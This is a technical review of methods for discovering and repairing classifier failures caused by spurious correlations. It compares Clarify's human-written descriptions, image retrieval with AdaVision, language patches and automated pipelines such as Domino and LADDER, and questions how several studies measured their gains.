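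Making a classifier rely on the shortcut makes its mistakes a better guide to which images are in the worst group. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes from each CLIP image embedding the directions that correspond to the class names, then trains a classifier on what remains. This classifier has less information about the bird, so it relies more on the background. With ResNet-50, its mistakes included 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, and 44% of the images it flagged were from that group. Just Train Twice found 44 of the 56, but only 24% of the images it flagged were from that group.

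In the earlier estimate based on Ghosal and Li's figures, CLIP found about as many, using phrases for land and water to pick out 47 of the 56 waterbirds on land. About 72% of the waterbirds it placed on land belonged there, but that figure excludes any landbirds, while the other figures may include them. So on Waterbirds, naming the background may let in fewer wrong images without finding many more of the rare ones. Zhu and colleagues need no annotator, but they still choose their final model by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels.

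## Does the method find and repair failures nobody knew about?

Researchers already knew the main shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA, but a development team would want to use Clarify to find unknown failures. To test this, Lee and colleagues searched ImageNet and wrote 31 descriptions of pictures that a classifier often got wrong. Most of these descriptions also predicted lower accuracy on new images, so the search found real weaknesses. The evidence that retraining repaired them is much weaker, because it comes from the same images that suggested the descriptions. Many of the descriptions may also reflect ImageNet's labels, which record one right answer even when a picture has several.

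### How the researchers searched 1,000 classes

ImageNet has over a million training images but only 50 validation images per class. Lee and colleagues trained a last layer on CLIP's ViT-L/14 image network in the standard way, then used software to choose which classes to examine. They dropped classes with accuracy below 20% or above 80%, because the annotator needs both errors and correct predictions to compare. For the remaining classes, the captioning model BLIP described each image, and the program KeyBERT extracted up to 50 keywords per class from the captions.

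They then kept the 100 or so classes whose keywords had the highest Error Scores. For each one, the page showed ten candidate keywords as a starting point, but the annotator could type anything.

The researchers did the annotation themselves. They knew how the system worked and had keyword suggestions, while the participants in the user study had neither. The case study therefore shows what an expert can find with help from a program, and it's unclear whether lay annotators would do as well.

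### "Sliding door" and 30 other descriptions

The "sliding door" class includes doors inside buildings and on the sides of cars. The classifier recognised the building doors but got every validation image of a car door wrong. Lee and colleagues explain that cars are unusually rare among the training images for this class, so the classifier treats a car as evidence against "sliding door". Typing "car" splits the class into the two kinds of picture.

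The table lists all 31 descriptions, sorted roughly by what they name.

| What the description names | Class and description |
|---|---|
| The background or setting | bighorn: rocky hillside; terrapin: pond; sidewinder: sand; partridge: tall grass; flatworm: coral reef; breastplate: museum display |
| People in the picture | bathtub: person; bikini: group of people; academic gown: many people in robes; sunscreen: person with sunburns; loupe: person holding a magnifying glass |
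| Other objects | sliding door: car; space bar: computer mouse; mouse: desk and laptop; monitor: monitor on a desk; lens cap: camera equipment; plate rack: machine; chocolate sauce: pastries with chocolate |
| A type, colour or state of the thing itself | cup: tea cup; weasel: snow weasel; wool: yarn ball; bakery: store front; projectile: rocket in a building; briard: shaggy dog; minivan: black minivan; velvet: pink velvet; mushroom: red; ear: green; letter opener: silver; rifle: wooden barrel; spotlight: shining |

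To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had identified these 31 failures before, and that may be true. But they are wrong to write that ImageNet had no previously known spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues had already studied ImageNet classifiers' known reliance on backgrounds and textures. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, had done a large-scale search of ImageNet for harmful spurious features and published a set of test images for them.

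Neuhaus's team also had stronger evidence that classifiers rely on spurious features, because they showed that such a feature could make a classifier predict a class even when the object was absent. Lee and colleagues infer reliance from lower accuracy on one side of each split, but those pictures could be harder for other reasons. A comparable test for sliding doors would count how often the classifier answers "sliding door" when shown rooms without one.

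### How much did retraining help?

Each description divides the images into two groups, and the minority split is the group on which the original classifier does worse. Retraining with the 31 descriptions raised average accuracy on the minority splits from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

The gain is modest, since the retrained classifier still gets more than 70% of these pictures wrong. The drop in accuracy also looks larger when counted in pictures. If the 0.2 points refer to the whole validation set, the retrained classifier makes about 100 more mistakes in 50,000 images. If the minority splits contain about 20 images each, it gains about 47 correct answers on them, so it must lose about 147 elsewhere, or roughly three for every one gained. However, the 0.2-point change could partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

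Such a trade could still be worthwhile if mistakes on the minority splits do more harm, which is easier to imagine for a medical classifier than for one that recognizes teacups.

### Scoring on the images that suggested the phrases

Lee and colleagues used the validation images to choose the phrases and then measured the gain on those same images. The classifier never trained on these images, but the researchers selected the slices based on its mistakes on them. Some of those mistakes would have been due to chance, so a different classifier would avoid some of them without being any better.

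A second set of ImageNet experiments shows how large this effect can be. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made an obvious mistake. They drew the images from the errors of one of the four, ViT-3B, so it got all 68 wrong. Most older and much weaker models, going back to AlexNet from 2012, got 10 to 25 right. Replacing ViT-3B with one of these would appear to improve accuracy on the 68 images by 15 to 37 points.

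The effect should be smaller for Clarify, because its slices include some images the first classifier got right, and the retrained classifier uses the same image network. But a few random changes in the predictions could still produce a gain of 7.6 points. Suppose a classifier gets 25 of a class's 50 images right, and a meaningless phrase happens to match 15 errors and 5 correct predictions. Accuracy on the matching slice is 25%. Suppose retraining then randomly corrects 4 of the 25 errors and spoils 4 of the 25 correct predictions. Accuracy on the whole class stays at 50%, but the matching slice gains an average of 2.4 correct predictions and loses 0.8, which raises its accuracy to 33%.

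Retraining with an automated pipeline's keywords produced no such gain, but those slices started at 45% accuracy, where this effect would be small.

The validation images also can't show that the 31 weaknesses are real. Lee and colleagues report that the original classifier did worse on the minority split in every class. This was bound to happen, because a phrase with a positive Error Score matches a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions.

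### What would settle the question?

New images would show whether the slices and the repair are real, and one suitable set already exists. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that produced the original validation set. They gathered new photographs from Flickr, had paid online workers check them, and released 10,000 images, about 10 per class, as ImageNet-V2. Every model they tested was less accurate on this set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images, since the models kept almost the same ranking.

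On ImageNet-V2, the original classifier did worse on the minority split in 25 of the 31 classes. If the descriptions were meaningless, it should do worse on that split in only about half the classes, and a result of 25 or more would happen by chance about once in 2,300 tries. Most of the descriptions therefore seem to identify pictures that are harder for the classifier. But with only about 10 images per class, the result is weak evidence about any single description.

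Lee and colleagues report ImageNet-V2 results for the original classifier but not for the retrained one, so we can't yet tell from ImageNet-V2 whether the repair works. It could provide only a rough test, because it has about 310 images for the 31 classes, of which perhaps 120 belong to the minority splits. A true gain of 7.6 points on those 120 would mean about 9 more correct answers, which might be just enough to distinguish from chance.

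An easier option is to write the phrases based on half of the original validation images and score the classifier on the other half. This works less well when a class contains many near-copies. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that 34 of the 50 validation images of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. A phrase describing this building could work well on both halves even if it fit other planetariums poorly.

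The other useful control is to retrain without meaningful descriptions, as with the random words suggested for Waterbirds and CelebA. The researchers could split each of the 31 classes at random into parts of the same sizes, retrain, and measure accuracy on the original minority splits. If accuracy still rose by several points, the descriptions would explain little of the gain. Using ImageNet-V2 for both versions would test the descriptions and the repair together.

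Some later work builds a statistical check into the search. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for failures in object detectors, tests whether errors become steadily more likely as a suspected feature becomes stronger. For sliding doors, this would mean checking that the error rate rises with similarity to "car", not just that it differs above and below one favourable threshold. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the ImageNet case study with either control.

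### Shortcut, rare type or second right answer?

Even a weakness that recurs on new images may not come from a spurious correlation. The classifier may have seen too few examples of an unusual type, or it may have given a reasonable answer that differs from ImageNet's label.

The last possibility is common. Vasudevan and colleagues had five expert reviewers examine 676 apparent mistakes by ViT-3B. In 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was wrong. Of the 378 real mistakes, 78% were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog, and only 13.8% (about 52 images, or 8% of the apparent mistakes) were spurious correlations. The 8% would probably be even lower under ImageNet's usual scoring, because the 676 images came from a set that already allowed several right answers per picture. Clarify's classifier is weaker than ViT-3B and may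 make different mistakes, but a second strong model had almost the same proportions.

Clarify's class filter drops every class above 80% accuracy, which probably makes label problems more common among the classes that remain. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 problematic classes, whose meanings overlap or whose objects usually appear together. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was right on 73.5% of the validation images in these classes, compared with 86.6% in the others.

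Several of the 31 classes have known problems:

- **Weasel ("snow weasel").** An expert consulted by Kisel and colleagues found that only 44% of the validation images had the correct label. Another 16% showed polecats and 10% domestic ferrets. A classifier that answers "polecat" for a polecat therefore counts as wrong. The description itself may be sound, because some weasels turn white in winter.
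- **Mouse ("desk and laptop").** One picture in this class contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a space bar.
- **Projectile ("rocket in a building").** ImageNet also has a "missile" class, and Vasudevan and colleagues merged the two because they overlap so heavily.
- **Bakery ("store front").** The same reviewers considered this class poorly defined because it covers both bakeries and baked goods.

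"Sliding door" may have the same problem. A photograph of a minivan with a sliding door fits both "minivan" and "sliding door", but ImageNet counts only one label as correct. If the classifier predicted "minivan", it recognised the picture correctly.

"Tea cup" looks more like a type of cup that the classifier handles badly than an incidental feature, such as "forest" for waterbirds. But ImageNet has a separate class for coffee mugs, so some of the errors could be disagreements about whether an object is a cup or a mug. The clearest candidates for true shortcuts are settings, such as tall grass for partridges, and colours, such as black for minivans.

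ImageNet-V2 can't distinguish between these explanations. Its makers copied the original labelling process, so a gap caused by overlapping classes would appear there too. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNet-V2, they found that 47 were correct answers or problems with the label.

### Is reweighting the right repair?

Reweighting makes sense when the labels are reliable and the feature is incidental, as tall grass is for partridges. For a rare type such as teacups, extra weight can also help, but giving it half the class's weight is arbitrary. A smaller increase might improve accuracy on teacups with less loss of accuracy on the rest of the class.

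When two labels are both right, reweighting teaches the classifier which one ImageNet recorded. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) notes that accurate models can use labelling biases to pick the "correct" answer among equivalent classes, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better recognition. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) raises the question of whether accuracy on ambiguous classes can improve without overfitting to the test set. For nearly 40% of the images in its experiments, people chose another label at least as often as ImageNet's.

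Some of the 31 corrections may work against each other. A photograph of a desk can contain a space bar, a mouse and a monitor but has only one recorded label. The descriptions for these three classes all raise the weight of desk scenes, so the classifier must learn to give three different answers to very similar pictures. Similarly, the description for "sliding door" raises the weight of vehicles that should be classified as sliding doors, and the one for "minivan" raises the weight of black vehicles that should be classified as minivans.

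For such classes, Kisel and colleagues suggest accepting any label that matches an object in the picture, or merging classes that mean the same thing. They estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes. With the scoring changed, the classifier would stay as it is, but its reasonable answers would no longer count as errors.

A reviewer can often tell which repair is needed from the classifier's wrong answers. If the class it chose is visible in the picture, the label is probably wrong. If not, similar training images may reveal a shortcut. Vasudevan and colleagues looked at such images for a hammer that ViT-3B had mistaken for a shovel. The ten most similar images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors.

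This review can take a lot of effort. One of ViT-3B's supposed errors was calling a yellow car a taxi. The reviewers accepted the answer only after they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up that city's taxis.

### New subgroups in CelebA

The user study is the only evidence that lay annotators can find failures the researchers didn't know about. Participants noticed that the CelebA classifier often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" people. Lee and colleagues describe these as previously unknown spurious correlations. They show example pictures but don't report accuracy on either subgroup before or after retraining.

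Neither subgroup is a spurious correlation in the usual sense, because hair shade is part of what makes someone blond. Dirty blond hair is close to light brown, so people may reasonably disagree about the label. Giving these pictures more weight would probably make the classifier call more brown-haired people blond. Bleached hair is a better candidate for reweighting, since it is clearly blond but may look unlike most of the class. But there is little evidence for it. "Bleach blonds" appears once in the list of participants' highest-scoring phrases and once in the list of phrases that produced their best classifiers, probably from the same person.

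A simple check would be to show the misclassified dark-blond portraits to several people who haven't seen the CelebA labels. If they mostly say "blond", the classifier has a weakness worth repairing. If they split between "blond" and "brown", retraining would only teach the classifier where CelebA's labellers happened to set the boundary between the two.

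## What if the training set has too few examples to reweight?

Reweighting changes how much each training image counts, but it can't add images. Waterbirds has 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, which is enough for Group DRO to work. With only five such pictures, the correction would be based on very little evidence, and with none, the description would match no images to reweight. A developer could still use the description in other ways, such as searching for new pictures or giving the model a rule.

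### Half a class's weight on five images

Suppose a class has 1,000 training images, only five of which show a rare setting, and a phrase correctly matches those five. Slice-balanced weighting gives each of the five a weight of 100 and each of the others about 0.5.

A training batch with 64 images from this class has a 73% chance of containing none of the five, so most updates don't use the slice at all. Most of the other batches contain only one of the five, and that image carries about three quarters of the class's weight in the batch.

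Showing the five images more often would make the updates steadier but add no information. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that, on average, this is equivalent to giving them more weight. Each of the five would appear about 100 times for every 1,000 images drawn from the class. Statisticians measure the information lost through uneven weights $w_i$ with the effective sample size:

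$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 20$$

For estimating an average, the 1,000 weighted images are worth about 20 equally weighted ones.

With only five pictures, the network can also learn coincidences. If half of all birds face left, the chance that all five face the same way is 1 in 16. A network can detect many such features, so all five pictures will probably share some by luck, and the network can use those instead of learning what a waterbird looks like. With 56 pictures, such a coincidence is practically impossible.

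Matching errors weaken the correction further. At the error rates Ghosal and Li measured for CLIP, a phrase would correctly match about four of the five rare images and wrongly match about 17 of the other 995. The rare images would then get only about 10% of the class's weight.

### Why extra weight can lead to memorisation

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, gave all four groups equal total weight and varied model size. On CelebA, the smallest network got 25.6% of the worst group's test images wrong. Larger networks made no mistakes on the training images, but their test error on the worst group rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%.

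"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" argues that a large network tends to learn whatever solution requires memorising the fewest images. On Waterbirds, that means relying on the background and memorising the birds that appear on unusual ones. Giving those exceptions more weight raises the penalty for misclassifying them, but the network can still avoid the penalty by memorising them instead of learning to recognise the birds. Discarding common images worked better than giving rare ones more weight. But if a class has only five rare images, cutting its common slice to the same size would leave only ten images in the class.

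Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the results early on, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. A network that can classify every training image correctly doesn't have to get some wrong to get others right, whatever their weights.

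Earlier theory explains why reweighting can fail to change a linear classifier. If the classifier can separate the training data perfectly and trains long enough without a penalty on large parameters, its boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on the positions of the examples, not their weights. Clarify trains a single linear layer, so the same could happen to it. This may be one reason Clarify barely changed the larger network's results on Waterbirds, though no published test confirms it.

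Reweighting works better with penalties on large parameters and with early stopping. Byrd and Lipton found that such penalties restored some of its effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), group weights worked well only when training stopped at the right moment. Larger groups can have the same problem. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) gave the blond and non-blond classes in CelebA equal weight and saw worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, which they attribute to overfitting to the 1,387 blond men. Choosing when to stop usually requires validation images from the rare group, and a team with five training examples is unlikely to have many.

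### Using the description to search for new pictures

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that finds pictures outside the dataset on a topic the user types, such as "stop sign". AdaVision embeds the topic with CLIP and fetches the closest matches from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images with text. It then runs the model on these pictures, and the user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.

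The next search uses the marked pictures as well as the words. The program picks up to three on-topic pictures, favouring those on which the model was confidently wrong, and blends their embeddings into one, $q_i$. It then searches from a random point on the arc between $q_i$ and the topic's embedding, $q_t$:

$$q = \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)\, q_t + \sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)\, q_i}{\sin\alpha}$$

α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. The results are close to the original words when λ is near 1 and to the earlier failures when it is near 0. Over several rounds, the search moves toward pictures the model gets wrong.

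A small classifier learns from the user's marks and puts likely failures first. When the user has found enough failures in one topic, the language model GPT-3 suggests other topics, for example by listing conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

Unlike Clarify's annotators, AdaVision's users write a description before they see whether the model makes mistakes, so they can find failures that never appear in the validation set.

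### How well did people find failures?

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from universities and industry, all with graduate-level training in machine learning or a closely related field. They tested strong models: an ImageNet classifier called ViT-H/14, Google's commercial object detector and a captioning model. Each person did one round with the full system and one with a plain search by topic. Rounds lasted 15 minutes for the detector and 20 for the other two.

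People found nearly twice as many failures with the full system as with plain search. A topic counted as a bug once it produced 8 failures for the detector or 10 for the other models. With the full system, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one bug, compared with 16 using plain search. Twelve found two or more with the full system, compared with one using plain search. Participants also rated the full system easier, at 3.05 against 4.10 on a five-point scale of difficulty.

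Some of the bugs came from spurious correlations. The classifier predicted microwaves on kitchen counters that had none, and cauldrons in pictures of witches' hats. Other bugs occurred in unusual conditions, such as when snow partly covered stop signs.

The plain search lacked topic suggestions, automatic sorting and searches based on earlier failures, so the user study can't show how much each feature helped. In a separate test on 12 broad topics, searches based on earlier failures found more new failures than searches based on words alone. Even so, 12 people with relevant training found no bug in 15 or 20 minutes with the full system, and it's unclear how well lay users would do.

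### Did the new pictures repair the classifier?

For the repair test, Gao and colleagues used 30 topics, such as "banana on kitchen countertop" and "lemon tea with lemon", from six ImageNet classes. Participants supplied the topics for four classes and one of the researchers supplied those for the other two, in sessions of up to 20 minutes per class. The researchers fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 20 pictures from each topic, 600 in all, and for comparison fine-tuned another copy on 600 generic pictures of the same six classes.

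| Tested on | Before | After generic pictures | After pictures of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 topics, new LAION pictures | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 topics, Google pictures | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other weak topics in the six classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| The six classes on ImageNet | 87.7% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| All of ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

This is better evidence than Clarify's ImageNet result because the test pictures are new and the gain also appears on pictures from a different source. But generic pictures produced more than half of the 18.6-point gain on LAION pictures, and the described topics added the other 8.7 points.

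Part of the improvement may come from the classifier predicting "banana" or "broom" more often, whatever the setting. That would explain why generic pictures help, and why accuracy also rises on weak topics that weren't in the training pictures. It could also cause mistakes in other classes, which would hardly change overall accuracy. The six classes make up only 300 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and their gain of about 16 correct answers could offset a similar loss in other classes.

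Gao and colleagues checked for such losses on 19 control topics, including kitchens with microwaves and witches with cauldrons. Accuracy on these stayed above 91%, so they found no sign of damage to the most similar classes. They warn that smaller networks may forget more during fine-tuning. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also argue that training on retrieved failures can make a model worse on images it used to get right.

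*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about training on failures. After fine-tuning on its own mistakes, a model that answers questions about images corrected about 83% of similar failures. But it had partly learned patterns in how the questions were written, because it still answered 47.5% of the question pairs correctly when a black image replaced the picture, compared with 1.9% before fine-tuning. Training on randomly chosen pairs instead corrected 73.4% of the failures, so choosing failures added only about 9 points.

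### Generating pictures instead of finding them

Image generators can supply pictures that a search can't find. No system from 2025 or 2026 seems to take a failure description written by a person, generate or retrieve training images from it, and then measure how much the classifier improves. The recent systems either use software to write the description or don't use one.

SafeFix uses GPT-4 to suggest attributes, such as hair colour, then finds values that are rare and on which the classifier has low accuracy. An image generator edits real training pictures to show those values while keeping their outlines. A second model rejects pictures that lack the attribute or no longer fit their class label, and 70% to 80% pass. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding 100 pictures raised accuracy on fabric objects from 65.9% to 75.6% and on pink objects from 69.9% to 74.8%.

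These gains are less certain than they look. The percentages for pink objects are consistent with a slice of 103 images, in which case the gain would be five more correct answers. Xu and colleagues also used the same validation images to find the weak slices and measure the repair, as Clarify's ImageNet study did. Their most useful control is a CelebA test in which the classifier struggled with yellow hair but not red hair. Adding images of yellow-haired people raised accuracy on that slice by 5.1 points, while adding images of red-haired people lowered accuracy on the red-haired slice by 0.8 points.

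More pictures alone don't solve the problem. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) added generic generated pictures of birds to Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5%. It rose to 77.5% when they generated more pictures like those in small clusters of training images. Retraining only the last layer on a balanced set of generated pictures gave 85.9%, compared with 80.8% for an equally large set of real training images. New pictures therefore seem to work better than reused ones, but the generator still had to learn each rare setting from existing examples.

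Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, rely less on rare examples than reweighting does. Their program cuts the bird out of a picture of a common type and paints in a bird of the other class, keeping the background. This can put a waterbird in a forest even if no training picture shows that combination. The program then discards pictures in which the replacement seems to have failed.

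An image generator could produce more examples from a typed description, but relying on text alone is risky. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) reports that prompts containing only a class name can produce images that show the wrong meaning of the word or have a visual style unlike the real data. Also giving the generator a real training image reduces both problems. People can check the results too. In *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026), an annotator compares each generated image with real ones and rejects obvious failures before training.

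### Giving the model a written rule

Language patches correct a model using a description of its failure, without collecting any examples of that failure. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) developed them for text classifiers. Each patch has the form "if c, then q", such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

One part of the model, the gate, estimates the probability g that the condition applies to the input x. Another, the interpreter, gives a new answer I that takes the consequence into account. The final answer mixes this with the original model's answer f:

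$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\, I(x,q) + [1 - g(x,c)]\, f(x)$$

For example, the original model might give "The tacos were the bomb" a 20% chance of being positive. If the gate gives a 90% chance that the patch applies and the interpreter gives a 95% chance that the sentence is positive, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 87.5%. For a sentence about police finding a bomb in a restaurant, the gate value should be close to zero, which leaves the original answer almost unchanged. If there are several patches, the model uses the one with the highest gate value.

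The model first has to learn to follow patches. Murty and colleagues trained it on artificial sentences containing invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could get the answer only by reading the patch. After this training, developers can add, edit or delete patches without retraining.

| Test | Without patches | With patches | Labelled examples needed to match |
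|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and business reviews mentioning stars | 93.1% | 94.5% | Over 100 |
| Reviews containing slang such as "bomb" | 89.1% | 93.2% | 16 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6% | 90.1% | Not tested |
| Deciding whether two people are married (F1 score) | 65.5 | 72.9 | Over 100 |

The F1 score combines how many married couples the model finds with how often it is right when it names one. For the slang reviews, fine-tuning on 16 labelled examples worked as well as the patches, but fine-tuning on more made the model worse at recognising the words' ordinary meanings. The patches kept accuracy on those meanings at 100%.

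The comparison doesn't count the work of writing the patches. Murty and colleagues read 10 to 20 errors for each task before writing any, so the patches save less human effort than they appear to in the table.

A patch can also do harm if the gate applies it to the wrong inputs. On the marriage task, six of the seven patches lowered the F1 score when used alone, one of them to 49.4. Using all seven together raised the score, because the gate was better at choosing the most relevant patch than at judging whether a single patch applied. Even then, the chosen patch was relevant in only 42.9% of the cases where the model changed its answer.

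It isn't obvious how to turn a Clarify phrase into a patch, because a phrase like "forest" only names something to ignore, while a patch must state what follows from a condition. A usable patch for birds might be "if the bird has webbed feet, then it is a waterbird", but Lee and colleagues expect people to find such rules hard to write. Murty's team tested patches only on text, so their results don't show whether an image classifier could follow them.

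### What each approach needs and can break

| | Reweighting | Retrieving new pictures | Language patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person provides | A phrase | A topic and marks on the pictures found | A rule with a condition and a conclusion |
| Training examples of the failure | Enough to show it in varied settings | None | None |
| Other needs | CLIP must recognise the feature | CLIP must recognise it, and the collection must contain it | A model trained to follow rules |
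| Work after each description | Retraining the last layer | Fine-tuning the network | None |
| Main risk | Memorising rare images, or losing accuracy on common ones | Forgetting, or favouring the repaired classes | Applying the rule to the wrong inputs |

No experiment seems to have compared all three on the same failure, and their published gains come from different models and tasks. Patches are the easiest to undo, since a developer can delete one.

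Because Clarify and AdaVision both use CLIP, a developer could try the same phrase in both. If it matches dozens of varied training images that actually show the failure, reweighting takes less work. If it matches only a few, the developer can use it to search for more. CLIP's blind spots limit both approaches, and Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical images. A team with the X-ray marker problem would probably have to collect new scans from the hospitals.

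## Do people write better descriptions than automated pipelines?

An automated description pipeline is a program that writes failure descriptions without an annotator. In the two direct comparisons so far, classifiers failed more often on pictures picked out by people's descriptions than on pictures picked out by the pipeline's. But researchers who build human-led tools ran both comparisons, and the people had advantages the pipelines lacked. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the pipelines have higher published scores than the average participant in Clarify's user study, though they used different networks and used the validation data differently. No published study seems to have compared people and pipelines on equal terms.

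### Domino: cluster the images, then name the clusters

Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published Domino in 2022, and many later pipelines use it as a baseline. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) summarises Domino's three steps as embedding, slicing and describing.

Domino first computes a CLIP embedding e for every validation image. It then sorts the images into clusters with a mixture model that also considers each image's correct class y and the classifier's answer ŷ. An image fits a cluster s well if this sum is high:

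$$\log P(s) + \log P(e \mid s) + \gamma\left[\log P(y \mid s) + \log P(\hat{y} \mid s)\right]$$

The constant γ sets how much weight the true class and the classifier's answer get relative to the picture's appearance. Because the clustering uses all three, a cluster tends to contain images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way, such as waterbirds shown among trees and misclassified as landbirds.

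Domino describes a cluster by computing a prototype embedding for it and choosing the text with the most similar embedding from a list prepared in advance. Nothing in this step checks that the chosen text makes sense. *HiBug2* (2025) cites "a photo of skiing at sandal" as a description this method can produce.

Other descriptions make sense but are too vague to use. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found that Domino's descriptions can be so generic that they don't identify what is special about a slice. In one test, Domino's top cluster contained 64% of all the false negatives, so it gave a developer little idea of what causes them.

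### Bias-to-Text: caption the mistakes and look for common words

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start from language instead of clusters. Their pipeline, Bias-to-Text, takes the validation images of one class that the classifier got wrong and has a captioning model write a sentence about each. A keyword extractor then picks up to 20 words or short phrases that are common in the captions. CLIP scores each keyword a by comparing its average similarity to the wrong and the correct images:

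$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, apparently in hundredths of a unit of similarity. "Bird" scored −0.09, because it fits the correct predictions about as well as the mistakes. For blond people, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" −1.63.

On one graphics card, the pipeline captioned all 19,867 CelebA validation images in about 30 minutes, and the other steps took less than a minute. The choice of captioning model mattered little for the main shortcuts. The pipeline produced "man", "forest" and "beach" with all five models that Kim and colleagues tried, but "rainforest" with only one.

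Keywords that score above 1.0 become group names for retraining. CLIP assigns each training image to the closest name, and Group DRO uses these assignments in place of true group labels.

The keyword score is less strict than Clarify's Error Score, because a few images can dominate an average. Suppose a class has 25 errors and 25 correct predictions, and a keyword has a similarity of 0.30 to five of the errors and 0.20 to the other 45 images. Its keyword score, in hundredths, is 2.0. A second keyword has a similarity of 0.215 to every error and 0.20 to every correctly classified image, so it scores 1.5. The Error Score reverses this order, with 0.2 for the first keyword and a perfect 1 for the second. The first scores low because no threshold catches more than five of the errors without matching all the other images.

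### LADDER: have a language model propose the causes

Ghosh and colleagues' pipeline, LADDER, looks for what the correct predictions have and the mistakes lack. It also starts from the classifier's own features, Φ(x), while Domino and Bias-to-Text see only the classifier's answers. Using the training images, the program learns a linear map π that turns these features into CLIP embeddings as accurately as it can. It then takes the validation images of one class and subtracts the average over the mistakes from the average over the correct predictions:

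$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{\text{correct}}\, \pi(\Phi(x)) - \text{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\, \pi(\Phi(x))$$

For waterbirds, Δ should point toward water. The program retrieves the 200 image captions whose embeddings are most similar to Δ, and these describe gulls on docks and ducks in the ocean.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives the captions but no images. It lists attributes that the classifier may depend on, such as boats or the ocean, and writes five test sentences for each. LADDER uses the average embedding of the five sentences to detect the attribute in images. If the error rate among images without the attribute is at least 10% higher than the error rate for the whole class, LADDER treats those images as an error slice.

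The repair resembles DFR, with pseudo-labels in place of group labels. For each hypothesis, the program marks whether each image in a held-out validation set has the attribute, then fits a new last layer on a balanced subset of those images. It classifies a new image using the layer whose hypothesis best matches that image.

This design avoids two of Clarify's limits. It allows several shortcuts per class, and it can describe a failure caused by something missing without using a word like "no", because the program names the attribute that the correct predictions share. On chest X-rays, the classifier found about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest tube and 31% in patients without one. Chest tubes are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so the classifier was missing most of the untreated patients.

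LADDER can also find causes that an annotator who only looks at pictures would be unlikely to think of. When Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model the records attached to mammograms instead of captions, it proposed age and the way the file encodes brightness. Accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10% between two brightness encodings.

### Clarify's phrases against Bias-to-Text's keywords

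Lee and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on the 31 ImageNet classes they had described. Their own phrase for a class was never the pipeline's top keyword, and it was among the top ten for only 5 classes. They then split each class by the pipeline's top keyword and retrained the classifier as they had with their own phrases.

| Descriptions | Accuracy on the minority splits before retraining | After retraining |
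|---|---|---|
| Researchers' phrases | 21.1% | 28.7% |
| Top Bias-to-Text keywords | 45.2% | 44.3% |

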